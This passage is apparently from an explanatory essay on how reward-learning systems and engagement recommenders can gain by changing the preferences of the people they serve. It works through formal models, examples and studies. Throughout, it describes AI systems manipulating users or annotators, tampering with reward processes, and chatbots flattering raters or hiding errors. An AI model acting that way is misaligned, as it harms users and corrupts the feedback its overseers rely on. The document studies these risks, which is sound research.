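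Training people to judge paths by a particular rule raised the share of their choices that fitted it, from 54% to 76% for points so far and from 69% to 75% for the best possible final score. In another experiment, changing only the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the share of choices that fitted the points-so-far rule from 55% to 65%. The groups in these experiments had only nine or ten people each, and in the question experiment the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for inattention or misunderstanding the game.

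The two questions are about different things. Someone with settled views could prefer one route while recognising that the other has better immediate outcomes, so the effect of the question doesn't show that people lacked stable preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function, meaning how much a person values each outcome. In the game this is largely true by design, because the researchers set the points themselves, taught them to everyone and excluded people who had not understood them. They also consider whether the training just taught people the points more thoroughly, but reject this because each kind of training made choices fit its own rule best.

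Participants' opinions of the rules support the idea that people's answers can change while the judgement behind them stays the same. The researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 among people who had learned to count points so far and 6.3 among those who had learned the other rule. The people who counted points mostly followed their rule, though they only half accepted it. Their labels were no more useful for learning, either. The researchers fitted reward functions to them using the matching formula and got poor results, apparently because that formula has trouble recovering the points in this game.

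When a rater compares chatbot answers, her reward function is whatever she values in an answer rather than a set table of points, and nobody can observe it separately from her responses. If training changes her labels, the developer can't tell whether it changed her preferences or only how she reports them. In Strandberg's survey experiments, people moved towards false answers they had argued for, which gives some reason to expect that practice in defending a standard could change what people prefer. Training raters to favour cautious answers might therefore produce very consistent labels. That consistency would be good evidence that the raters had learned the rule, but not that they preferred cautious answers before the training or that the chatbot's users will prefer them.

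## Why a system that learns from feedback may gain by changing the person

In the studies described so far, a psychologist or a developer influenced people, usually knowingly. A system that learns from feedback might influence people without anyone planning it, because its score can rise in two ways. It can get better at finding what a person already wants, or it can change her so that she wants what it offers. Several groups of researchers have worked out mathematically when changing her is the better strategy.

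### A decision process with a changeable person

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes a situation and picks an action. A reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the situation may change. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

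Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people who change. They add the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers anything inside her that affects how she rates the system's actions. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- the situations the system can face
- the cognitive states the person can be in
- the actions the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
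- a separate reward function for each cognitive state

Each reward function rates every action, including actions the system would take while the person was in another cognitive state. This is realistic, since a sober woman can have firm views about whether her friends should let her drive when she is drunk. But two reward functions can disagree about the same action, and the model does not specify which one the system should follow.

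Carroll and colleagues define a cognitive state to include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods can't separate them. If someone rates a restaurant suggestion highly only because she is hungry, the reward model learns the high rating without learning that hunger caused it.

One way to define a system's influence on a person is to compare her with an inaction baseline, which is how her cognitive state would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy influences her if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences her. By this definition, a system can influence someone by keeping her the same, as when a feed keeps a teenager fond of a cartoon she would otherwise have outgrown.

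The baseline is hard to apply to a feed because a feed always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing, and admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### When influence starts to pay

Bob, whose taste for conspiracy theories depends on whether a system shows them to him, has two cognitive states. Showing him one puts him in the influenced state at the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the natural state. He rates the system's actions as follows:

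| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. It can do nothing throughout, which earns 10 points a step, or show him conspiracy theories throughout, which earns −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one.

| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob |
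|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob scores 110 points less than doing nothing at the first step and 90 points more at each later step. Over H steps, its advantage is therefore 90(H − 1) − 110, which is negative for one or two steps and positive for three or more. At these longer horizons, every policy that maximises the total score turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

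Even if Bob knew what the first conspiracy video would do to him, rating it far below −100 would not reliably protect him. A rating of −1,000 would only delay the problem, since influencing him would still yield more total reward from the 13th step. To protect himself at any horizon, he would have to lower his rating as the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues argue that if natural Bob may adjust his ratings strategically, influenced Bob may raise his own in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

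The example proves that an objective can reward unwanted influence, but not that real objectives often do. The same numbers can also describe influence many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues apply them to an AI personal trainer whose user resents its nudges while she is tired but wants them once she has exercised.

### Whose ratings count

Instead of taking each rating from Bob as he is at that moment, a system could use the ratings of Bob as he is at the end, or as he was at the start. If R(θ, a) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a, these objectives are:

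real-time reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

final reward = R(θ_end, a₀) + R(θ_end, a₁) + R(θ_end, a₂) + …

initial reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₀, a₁) + R(θ₀, a₂) + …

The full formulas also include the outside situation, which never changes in Bob's case. If Bob starts in his natural state, ten steps give these totals:

| Whose ratings count | Doing nothing | Influencing Bob |
|---|---|---|
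| Bob at each moment (real-time) | 100 | 800 |
| Bob at the end (final) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob at the start (initial) | 100 | −1,000 |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. Each click depends on what the user is like at the time, and the system adds the clicks up. It therefore gains if a few weeks of lower engagement turn her into someone who clicks more.

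Adding up ratings in this way assumes that a point means the same thing in every cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a woman rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 once the system has influenced her. In both states she prefers inaction by 5 points. Yet ten steps of inaction score 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then doing nothing scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains by acting against her wishes because influencing her raises her ratings. An engagement system compares states this way by default, because it counts every click equally, whatever state the user is in.

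Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better with hindsight. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles it, since an annotator judges an answer after reading all of it. If the answer flattered her or hid a mistake, she rates it in the state of mind it produced. This rewards influence even sooner than real-time reward does. Over a single step, Bob rates his conversion at +100 if he has been converted and inaction at +10 if he has not, and his original objection to being converted is not counted.

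Carroll and colleagues concede that this comparison with RLHF stretches the idea of a preference change. It treats each fragment of text as a step and assumes that the annotator returns to the same starting state before reading each answer. If a whole answer counts as one step, ordinary RLHF optimizes only one step ahead. In either case, the chatbot gains during training by influencing the annotator, who may never use it.

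Initial reward counts only Bob's original ratings, so a system can't raise its score by changing how he rates things. This resembles learning a reward model once and then training a system to satisfy it over long interactions. But such a system can still encourage harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that has learned what a user called Charlie wants at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

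Charlie's case is an example of lock-in, in which a system holds a person to the preferences he had when the system learned them. If the system learned Bob's preferences in his natural state, it leaves him alone, but if it learned them after he became a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovers and objects, it converts him again. Refitting the reward model every month might not help, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

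A system can also protect the preferences it learned by blocking experiences that might change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Overcooked, a video game in which a human player and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onion deliveries but only one serving, and the researchers assume that players come to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who enjoys only serving gets one point of enjoyment per soup. If she came to enjoy only delivering onions, she would get three, so a robot that maximises real-time or final reward may gain by getting in her way until she starts delivering onions. A robot that maximises initial reward may instead keep her from ever delivering an onion, even when a delivery would help the team, because she might come to enjoy it and serve less.

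An assistant that follows a person's original ratings can even turn him into someone who regrets the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life. An assistant following his initial ratings should still persuade him and keep him writing permanently, even though he would then rate each further step at −10. Its choice would be the same if he rated each step at −1,000, because only his initial ratings count. Under real-time reward, which does so badly in Bob's case, the assistant would not try to change Derek.

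The comparisons with real training methods depend on some generous assumptions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from its data about her, that everyone changes in the same ways, and that training covers enough of the situations the system will meet. Real feedback mixes ratings from many people in many states. They expect training on such a mixture to still create incentives to influence people, because the mixture would weigh a person's different selves correctly only by luck, which is plausible, though they do not prove it.

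### What a long horizon does

Influence pays in Bob's case because its cost comes once and its benefit recurs. Carroll and colleagues generalise this in their Theorem 1, which applies under the following conditions:

- The model has finitely many situations and actions, and nothing happens at random.
- The person has two possible cognitive states. The system can move her from the first to the second, and she can never return.
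- After the move, some policy earns a higher average real-time reward per step, in the long run, than any policy that never influences her.

Under these conditions, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence her if the horizon is long enough.

Suppose that influencing a user loses 1,000 points of engagement at first and then gains one extra point per step. Influencing her yields more total engagement once she has spent more than 1,000 steps in the new state. A larger initial loss or a smaller gain per step delays this but can't prevent it, because the loss is fixed and the gain keeps accumulating.

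The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, though the arithmetic is similar. It also assumes that the system earns more reward from serving the person after influencing them, which is the assumption most in doubt in practice. The woman with the woodworking videos meets this condition only if she clicks more as an enthusiast than she would have on the best videos for her old tastes. Some changes of taste would make her click less, and a long horizon gives the system no reason to produce those.

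### Why a short horizon is no cure

A developer might respond by training the system to look only one step ahead, which researchers call making it myopic. With real-time reward, such a system would leave Bob alone in his natural state. It also could not carry out any multi-step plan during training. But some kinds of influence increase reward immediately.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives 10 points for ordinary news and 12 for clickbait. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she gives only 4 points for everything after that. A myopic system picks the clickbait, because 12 is more than 10. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 12 + 9 × 4 = 48 points, while showing only news earns 100. Even a system that looked two steps ahead and replanned at every step would always choose news. YouTube explored longer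 horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer planning horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile, though. A system that plans over months might learn to build a compulsive habit in a person, which a myopic system could not do.

Some influence beats inaction only at intermediate horizons. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one point each step. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction 5. Influence leads by 10 to 6 over six steps and stays ahead up to fifteen, but trails by 15 to 16 over sixteen. A developer who cut the horizon from twenty steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence the person.

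It can also be difficult to tell whether a system is myopic. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 picked each video by predicting how long the user would watch in that session. The system planned only one step ahead, but the watch time it predicted depended on everything up to the end of the session, including the videos it would pick later. If a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records how long people watch, and retrains the predictor on the results, the new predictions reflect the system's own later choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle ends at the same policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

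The effect may be weaker in practice because the predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder what the model picks. But a developer who wants a myopic system has to check what the predicted number measures as well as how far ahead the algorithm plans, because a model that predicts next month's visits is less myopic than one that predicts the next click.

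### Rigging, tampering and hidden incentives

Other researchers have studied the same problem by asking whether a system can corrupt what it is supposed to learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function from a person while already trying to earn reward. The agent can then optimise the person's feedback, like anything else that affects its score.

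Suppose a household robot assigns equal probability to its owner preferring tea and preferring coffee. Tea is easier to make well, so the robot's expected score is 10 points if she answers "tea" and 4 if she answers "coffee". Asking a neutral question gives it an expected score of 7, while asking a leading question that always gets the answer "tea" raises this to 10. The robot's learning process is riggable, meaning that the robot can push it towards a reward function that gives a higher score.

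Now suppose the robot can't lead her towards tea but can save time by asking so confusingly that she answers at random. She will still say "tea" half the time, so the robot has not pushed the result in its own favour. But if she prefers coffee, its behaviour has affected what it learned. A stricter standard, that the learning process be uninfluenceable, also rules this out. In such a process, the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't control, so the agent can only discover them. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes such a process as unriggable given all the background information about the universe.

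*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* shows that when the learning process is riggable, an agent may choose a policy that is certain to lower its reward according to every reward function it is considering. The woman who became a more generous rater is a similar case. Both of her reward functions favoured inaction, but the system still gained by influencing her.

Learning is hard to make uninfluenceable when the system can change the person. If months of the robot's tea have given its owner a taste for tea, her answer to even a neutral question will be one the robot helped to produce. A developer could use only the preferences she had before the robot arrived, which it cannot control, but that risks lock-in. Other proposals use the preferences she would have had without the system or, like *Constructive Alignment*, limit how far and how fast the system may shift her from a baseline.

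In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when interfering with the reward process becomes an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another. They used causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show how an agent's decisions affect the world and the agent's reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function's inputs or with the function itself. With a human rater, the comparable cases would be a chatbot that hides its errors from her and one that convinces her that errors don't matter.

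Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that together can stop both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals. In one of their designs, the agent evaluates plans using its current reward function, so it has no direct reason to change that function. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is essentially the initial reward objective. The assistant that turns Derek into a poet also has no direct reason to change his preferences, but it changes them anyway, because he wants to become a poet and becoming one changes what he prefers.

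*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) examines a content recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better by improving its predictions or by changing who its users are and what they want, so that their clicks become easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for such a change, which an algorithm causes in its own future data. An incentive to cause the shift counts as hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

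Changes to the training can reveal a hidden incentive to influence people. For example, a company might train several versions of a recommender to predict only the next click, then keep whichever version brings the most users back after a month. Although each version is trained only on the next click, the monthly selection favours any version that happens to make people more dependent on the service. The developers could introduce this incentive without changing the learning algorithm.

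### From incentive to behaviour

The main objection to all of these results is that an objective may reward influence without the trained system ever attempting it, because the mathematics describes the best possible policies and training often does not find them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues in general that analysing incentives with causal diagrams is descriptive, and that an incentive affects an agent's behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. An incentive to influence people will change what a system does only if the system is able to influence them, training leads it to try, and the training signal rewards it for the result.

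A system's ability to change a preference depends on the person as well as the system. Laboratory experiments most easily shift preferences about unfamiliar things, and a feed that introduces people to things they have never seen acts on preferences of this kind. Even if the objective rewarded changing a 50-year-old's religion, that incentive might never matter, because no sequence of videos would change it.

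Bob's case shows why exploration matters. Suppose the system normally leaves him alone but sometimes shows him conspiracy theories to explore. A single attempt loses 100 points when he sees the video. By then he is a conspiracy theorist who wants more, so the system loses another 100 when it goes back to doing nothing. Inaction would have earned 20 points over those two steps, so the attempt leaves the system 220 points worse off. Two attempts in a row leave it 130 points worse off, three leave it 40 worse off, and four leave it 50 better off. If the system tries conspiracy theories at random on 1% of steps, four in a row will begin about once in 100 million steps.

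Influence is sometimes easier to discover than this calculation implies. A system that can recognise when Bob has become a conspiracy theorist needs only two attempts in a row to find out that he welcomed the second. A service with 100 million users also takes 100 million steps when each user watches one video. And influence often doesn't reduce the reward at first. If each woodworking video makes a woman slightly more likely to click on the next, training can reward every small move in that direction, so the system doesn't have to find a whole plan by chance.

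The system must also link the reward to the actions that led to it. If videos in January cause extra clicks in June, a system that learns from single sessions will not connect them. Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a certain sequence of videos raises a user's later click rate from 5% to 5.5%. To compare people who saw the sequence with people who did not, a developer would need about 16,000 later recommendations in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. A small app might never collect that much data about one sequence, while a large platform could do so within minutes.

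The system doesn't need a concept of preferences or an aim to change them for this to happen. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which can include behaviour that scored well because it influenced the people giving feedback.

A system can also influence people without gaining from it. A feed that picked videos at random would still expose people to new things, and some would acquire new tastes. Carroll and colleagues deliberately count such side effects in their definition of an influence incentive, provided that every best policy has them, whereas Everitt and colleagues are concerned with influence that helps the agent earn reward. The third premise of the argument from malleable preferences is that a system gains by shifting people's responses, so it requires the narrower idea. An experiment that finds a change in the users of a feed or a chatbot therefore supports the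 premise only if there is also reason to think the change raised the system's score.

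## Recommender systems optimised for engagement

After six months, the woman with the video app was clicking on a much larger share of the woodworking videos it offered. At least four different things could explain the rise:

- The app has learned a preference she already had. It has found, say, that she likes hand tools and has no interest in power tools.
- The app exploits an impulse that she disowns. She can't resist videos of workshop accidents, and the next morning she wishes she had gone to bed.
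- She has formed a habit of opening the app whenever she sits down on the sofa, and she watches whatever it offers.
- Her preference has changed, and she would now pick a woodworking video over the cookery videos she used to like better.

A company could tell these apart more easily by testing her outside the feed. It could offer her the same varied menu of videos in her first month and again in her sixth. If the app had only learned about her, her choices would be much the same both times, but if her preference had changed, they would differ. If she were clicking on impulse, what she clicked at night would differ from what she said the next day that she had wanted to watch. A habit would weaken when something disrupted her routine, such as a new phone without the app on its first screen. More than one explanation can be true of the same person.

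### When more engagement means less enjoyment

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company that sincerely wants to please its users can still serve them badly if it can observe only what they do. They set aside the possibility that companies that rank by engagement simply care more about advertising revenue than about their users.

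They start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before he notices. A host who concludes that he loves chips and refills the bowl may be doing the opposite of what the guest wants. Their model likewise divides each user into an impulsive part, system 1, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a deliberate part, system 2, which thinks ahead and considers the whole evening. If an item tempts system 1, the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing that system 1 may keep the user there.

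Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2
- W is the value of whatever else she could have done in that time
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more
- p is the chance that an item tempts system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness

A session then has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, the user gains v − W per item on average. Once it has had enough, she gains nothing from further items and loses W on each one, until system 1 happens not to be tempted. Adding the two phases gives

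expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. These are the results for several feeds:

| Moreishness (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

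The company sees only the number of items, so it can't distinguish between the users in the last two rows, where that number is 20 for both. One kept scrolling after she had had enough and gained nothing from her session, while the other stayed interested for longer and gained more than anyone else in the table.

If moreishness rises slightly above 0.909, opening the app has a negative net value for the user, so system 2 chooses not to open it. Engagement, which had risen at every earlier step, then falls from 20 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. They connect the sudden drop with heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

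Moreish content can also be good for people. Suppose that the average value of an item rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, because the videos that grip system 1 are also more enjoyable. Net value then climbs from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 when p is 0.68 and a session lasts about 12 items. A company following engagement would not notice this peak and would keep raising p to about 0.95, where sessions last nearly 30 items and net value is again zero.

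The model assumes that users predict their own sessions correctly. Someone who always believes that she will watch only ten videos tonight would keep opening the app after its net value to her had turned negative, so the drop in engagement that would signal a problem might never come. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's wishes as the person's actual preferences. This is a judgement about which system to favour, and some people's plans for themselves are too strict.

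People's preferences don't change in this model, so the tenth session is no more tempting than the first. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction because models of addiction include the effect of past use on later enjoyment. Long sessions that people regret are therefore evidence against using engagement to measure what they value, but not evidence that a feed has changed their preferences.

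### How far ahead a user has to think

A user who knows that an app learns from her clicks might try to train it by ignoring videos she wishes she didn't want to watch. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. In one of Shirali's examples, a woman using a music app at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts one of the singer's songs, she keeps the app playing for longer, so an app that maximises listening time recommends the singer's songs.

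If enough of the app's users want calm music, it will start with calm music anyway. In the harder case, most people's behaviour favours the singer, and she has to show that she is different by refusing a song she would have enjoyed. Suppose calm music is worth 10 points to her and the singer 8. Skipping costs her 8 points now and gains her 2 points on every later song. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next song compared with this one. Skipping is worth it to her if

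γ × 10 > 8

so γ has to be more than 0.8. Shirali converts this weight into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of songs she takes into account. The general condition is

horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

Here the user's horizon must exceed 5 songs. It would have to exceed 10 if the singer were worth 9 points, and 20 if the singer were worth 9.5. A user with a shorter horizon plays the singer all afternoon, and the app infers from her behaviour that this is what she came for.

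A slightly annoying button for flagging unwanted recommendations can help, because the user can then show what she doesn't want without giving up every song by the singer. Suppose pressing it takes 1 point from her score, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. By Shirali's formula, the horizon she needs falls from 5 songs to 3.5. The press is informative because it is annoying, and people who really want the singer have no reason to put up with that.

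These figures are probably too optimistic. Shirali assumes the app starts with accurate data on how each kind of user behaves, so a single refusal identifies her. If the app needed five refusals to identify her, the loss would be 40 points instead of 8, and she would need 20 further songs to recover it. Shirali's model also holds her interests fixed during a session, so an afternoon of the singer cannot make calm music less appealing to her.

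### Preference change as an update rule

To study feeds that change tastes, researchers need a rule for how a preference shifts after each recommendation. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that such rules should come from psychology, and they write three. The first two model mere exposure and operant conditioning, the tendency to repeat actions that turned out well. The third models hedonic adaptation, in which feelings about something drift back to a baseline as people get used to it.

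The full rules apply to long lists of attributes, but a single number is enough to see how they work. Let the woman's interest in woodworking run from −1 (she avoids it) to 1 (she loves it), and let every woodworking video have the value 1. Her rating of a video is then equal to her interest. With g as the speed of change, the rules are:

mere exposure: new = old + g × (video − old)

operant conditioning: new = old + g × |surprise| × (±video − old)

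hedonic adaptation: new = old + g × (baseline − old)

In the second rule, the sign is plus if the video was better than she expected and minus if it was worse. The surprise is the arctangent of the difference between the two ratings (hers minus the expected one), which limits the effect of very large surprises. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts the explanation beside it. Her expected rating is an average of her past ratings, which can give more weight to recent ones.

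Suppose her interest starts at 0.2, g is 0.1 and her baseline is 0. For operant conditioning, suppose also she has rated one earlier video at 0 and her expectation is a plain average.

| Woodworking videos watched | Mere exposure | Operant conditioning | Hedonic adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

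Her interest rises quickly under mere exposure and would eventually approach 1. Under operant conditioning, each video raises it less than the last, because her expectations also rise and the surprise shrinks. A disappointment also changes her interest more than an equally large pleasant surprise. If a video rates 0.2, her interest falls by about 0.035 when she expected 0.5, but rises by only 0.023 when she expected −0.1. Under hedonic adaptation, her interest fades whatever the app shows her.

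If mere exposure and adaptation act together, at speeds of 0.1 and 0.05 respectively, a constant supply of woodworking videos holds her interest at about 0.67. If the supply stops, her interest falls by 5% at each step and halves in about 14 steps. A researcher who tested her long after she deleted the app would find no trace of its influence, even though it had influenced her for as long as she used it.

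Curmei and colleagues offered these rules as examples of a method and did not fit them to data from a real feed. But the experiments they cite suggest the effects can be large. In one, each additional exposure to pictures of invented products raised ratings of the products' shape by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, though by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the products were. In another, enjoyment of a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

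The mere exposure rule never produces boredom, whereas in laboratory experiments liking can fall again with enough repetition. When Curmei and colleagues simulated the operant rule with a recommender that always picks the top-scoring item, the simulated users went through cycles of growing enthusiasm, disappointment, complete loss of interest and renewed enthusiasm. They know of no such cycles in the psychological literature. The cycles may be a peculiarity of feeds that psychologists have never had reason to study, or the rule may be wrong. A company that runs a feed could look for such cycles in its own records.

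Curmei and colleagues also built a recommender that suggests only items in the direction a user's estimated tastes have just moved. It did worse than a standard method for users with fixed tastes, but for users who followed the mere exposure rule it did better on both engagement and the variety of what they watched, because it kept pushing them towards new tastes. Companies sometimes measure variety to guard against feeds that narrow people's interests, but a company that checked engagement and variety would approve this system even though it succeeds by steering its users' tastes.

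People might protect themselves by watching less when they notice that they are changing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who become less likely to click when their opinion has drifted too far from where it began. Suppose a user's original opinion is 0, the feed keeps recommending content at 1, and after each click her new opinion is 50% her original one, 30% her current one and 20% the content. If she clicks every time and no friends influence her, her opinion settles at about 0.29. If she then ignores two recommendations, it falls to 0.04.

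Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her original view. The feed then stops influencing her directly, although it can still influence her through friends who keep clicking. This protection comes partly from the model's assumption that people's opinions move back towards their original views when they stop watching. It also requires her to know what she used to think. In the choice blindness experiments, many participants failed to notice when researchers reversed answers the participants had given minutes earlier, so a drift in opinion over six months may be very hard to detect.

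### Recommenders trained on simulated users

In two early simulations, researchers trained recommenders on artificial users whose preferences could change, to test whether the recommenders would learn to score higher by influencing those users.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes a simulated feed that recommends 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user's chance of clicking on a post depends on its source and is at most 75%. Seeing posts from the opposing side gradually makes users more loyal to their own side, an effect that some studies of social media have reported. The recommender can see what users click, but not their opinions.

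A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a recommender can get more clicks by first showing a user posts she is unlikely to click on. A right-wing user initially clicks on half of right-wing posts and a tenth of left-wing posts, and each left-wing post she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on a right-wing one by 1.1. Thirty right-wing posts would get 15 clicks on average. Four left-wing posts followed by 26 right-wing ones would get 0.4 + 26 × 0.732, or about 19.4.

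The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action by trial and error, and it learned to exploit the polarisation effect. They count a system as exploiting its influence if it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, where they can remove the effect, but a company can't remove it for its real users.

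In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a group of users whose tastes varied along a single dimension. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time drove the users' tastes towards one point, and a myopic recommender did so to a lesser degree. When the users saw random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them, so a system trained to maximise engagement over time gets more of it when people acquire those tastes.

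These simulations show that ordinary training methods can find and use an influence on preferences when one exists. They can't show how strong that influence is in people, because the researchers built it into the simulations. Evans and Kasirzadeh described their polarisation effect as greatly simplified and meant only to give the recommender something to exploit. The users in the other simulation follow an economic theory in which people adopt preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. Curmei and colleagues object that the researchers did not discuss whether this theory is relevant to recommender systems. Curmei and colleagues also note that audits of real platforms had not found the strong extremism that theoretical models predict. Carroll and colleagues wrote at the time that the extent of unwanted influence in practice had yet to be measured.

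In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent simulation that started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Simulated users continued these histories, taking some of their choices from a recommender and making the rest themselves, while the recommender retrained at regular intervals on their choices. The researchers varied the share of choices that came from the recommender and tried many recommendation methods.

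When the researchers fixed how much simulated customers relied on the recommender and followed the same customers over time, the variety of what they consumed fell under every method and in both datasets. Yet at the end of the simulation, customers who relied more on the recommender seemed to consume a wider variety than those who relied less. Heavier reliance affected the variety customers started with more than how it changed over time. A company that compared heavy and light users on a single day could therefore conclude that its recommender increases variety while everyone's choices were narrowing.

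This narrowing doesn't require anyone's taste to change. When simulated customers choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider come from what is popular overall, 40% from what they bought or played before, and 20% from things they have never tried. Each choice makes the same item more likely to be among the options next time, so the options narrow and people consume less variety even if their tastes are fixed. Falling variety in a real feed is therefore weak evidence of changed preferences, unless people also choose more narrowly from options the feed didn't select.

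### A campaign to send people to bed

Changing a feed for randomly chosen users is the clearest way to find out how it affects people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses such an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the ranking system gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

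Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. The campaign increased the app use it was meant to reduce. During that week, the first group used the app 14.75% more than the second between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, was unaffected.

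The difference outlasted the campaign. In a week-by-week analysis, night use was 13.8% higher during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer distinguish the difference from zero.

One explanation is that the system's estimates of users' preferences improved while the preferences themselves stayed the same. Before the campaign, the system may have underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and because it rarely showed them any, it had too little data to correct the error. The reminders forced it to try these videos. Users watched them, and the system updated its estimates and kept recommending videos that suited them better. Another explanation is that the campaign changed the users, for example by giving them a taste for celebrity videos or a habit of staying up late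 on the app.

To separate these explanations, Luo and colleagues split what people watched into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommendations watched

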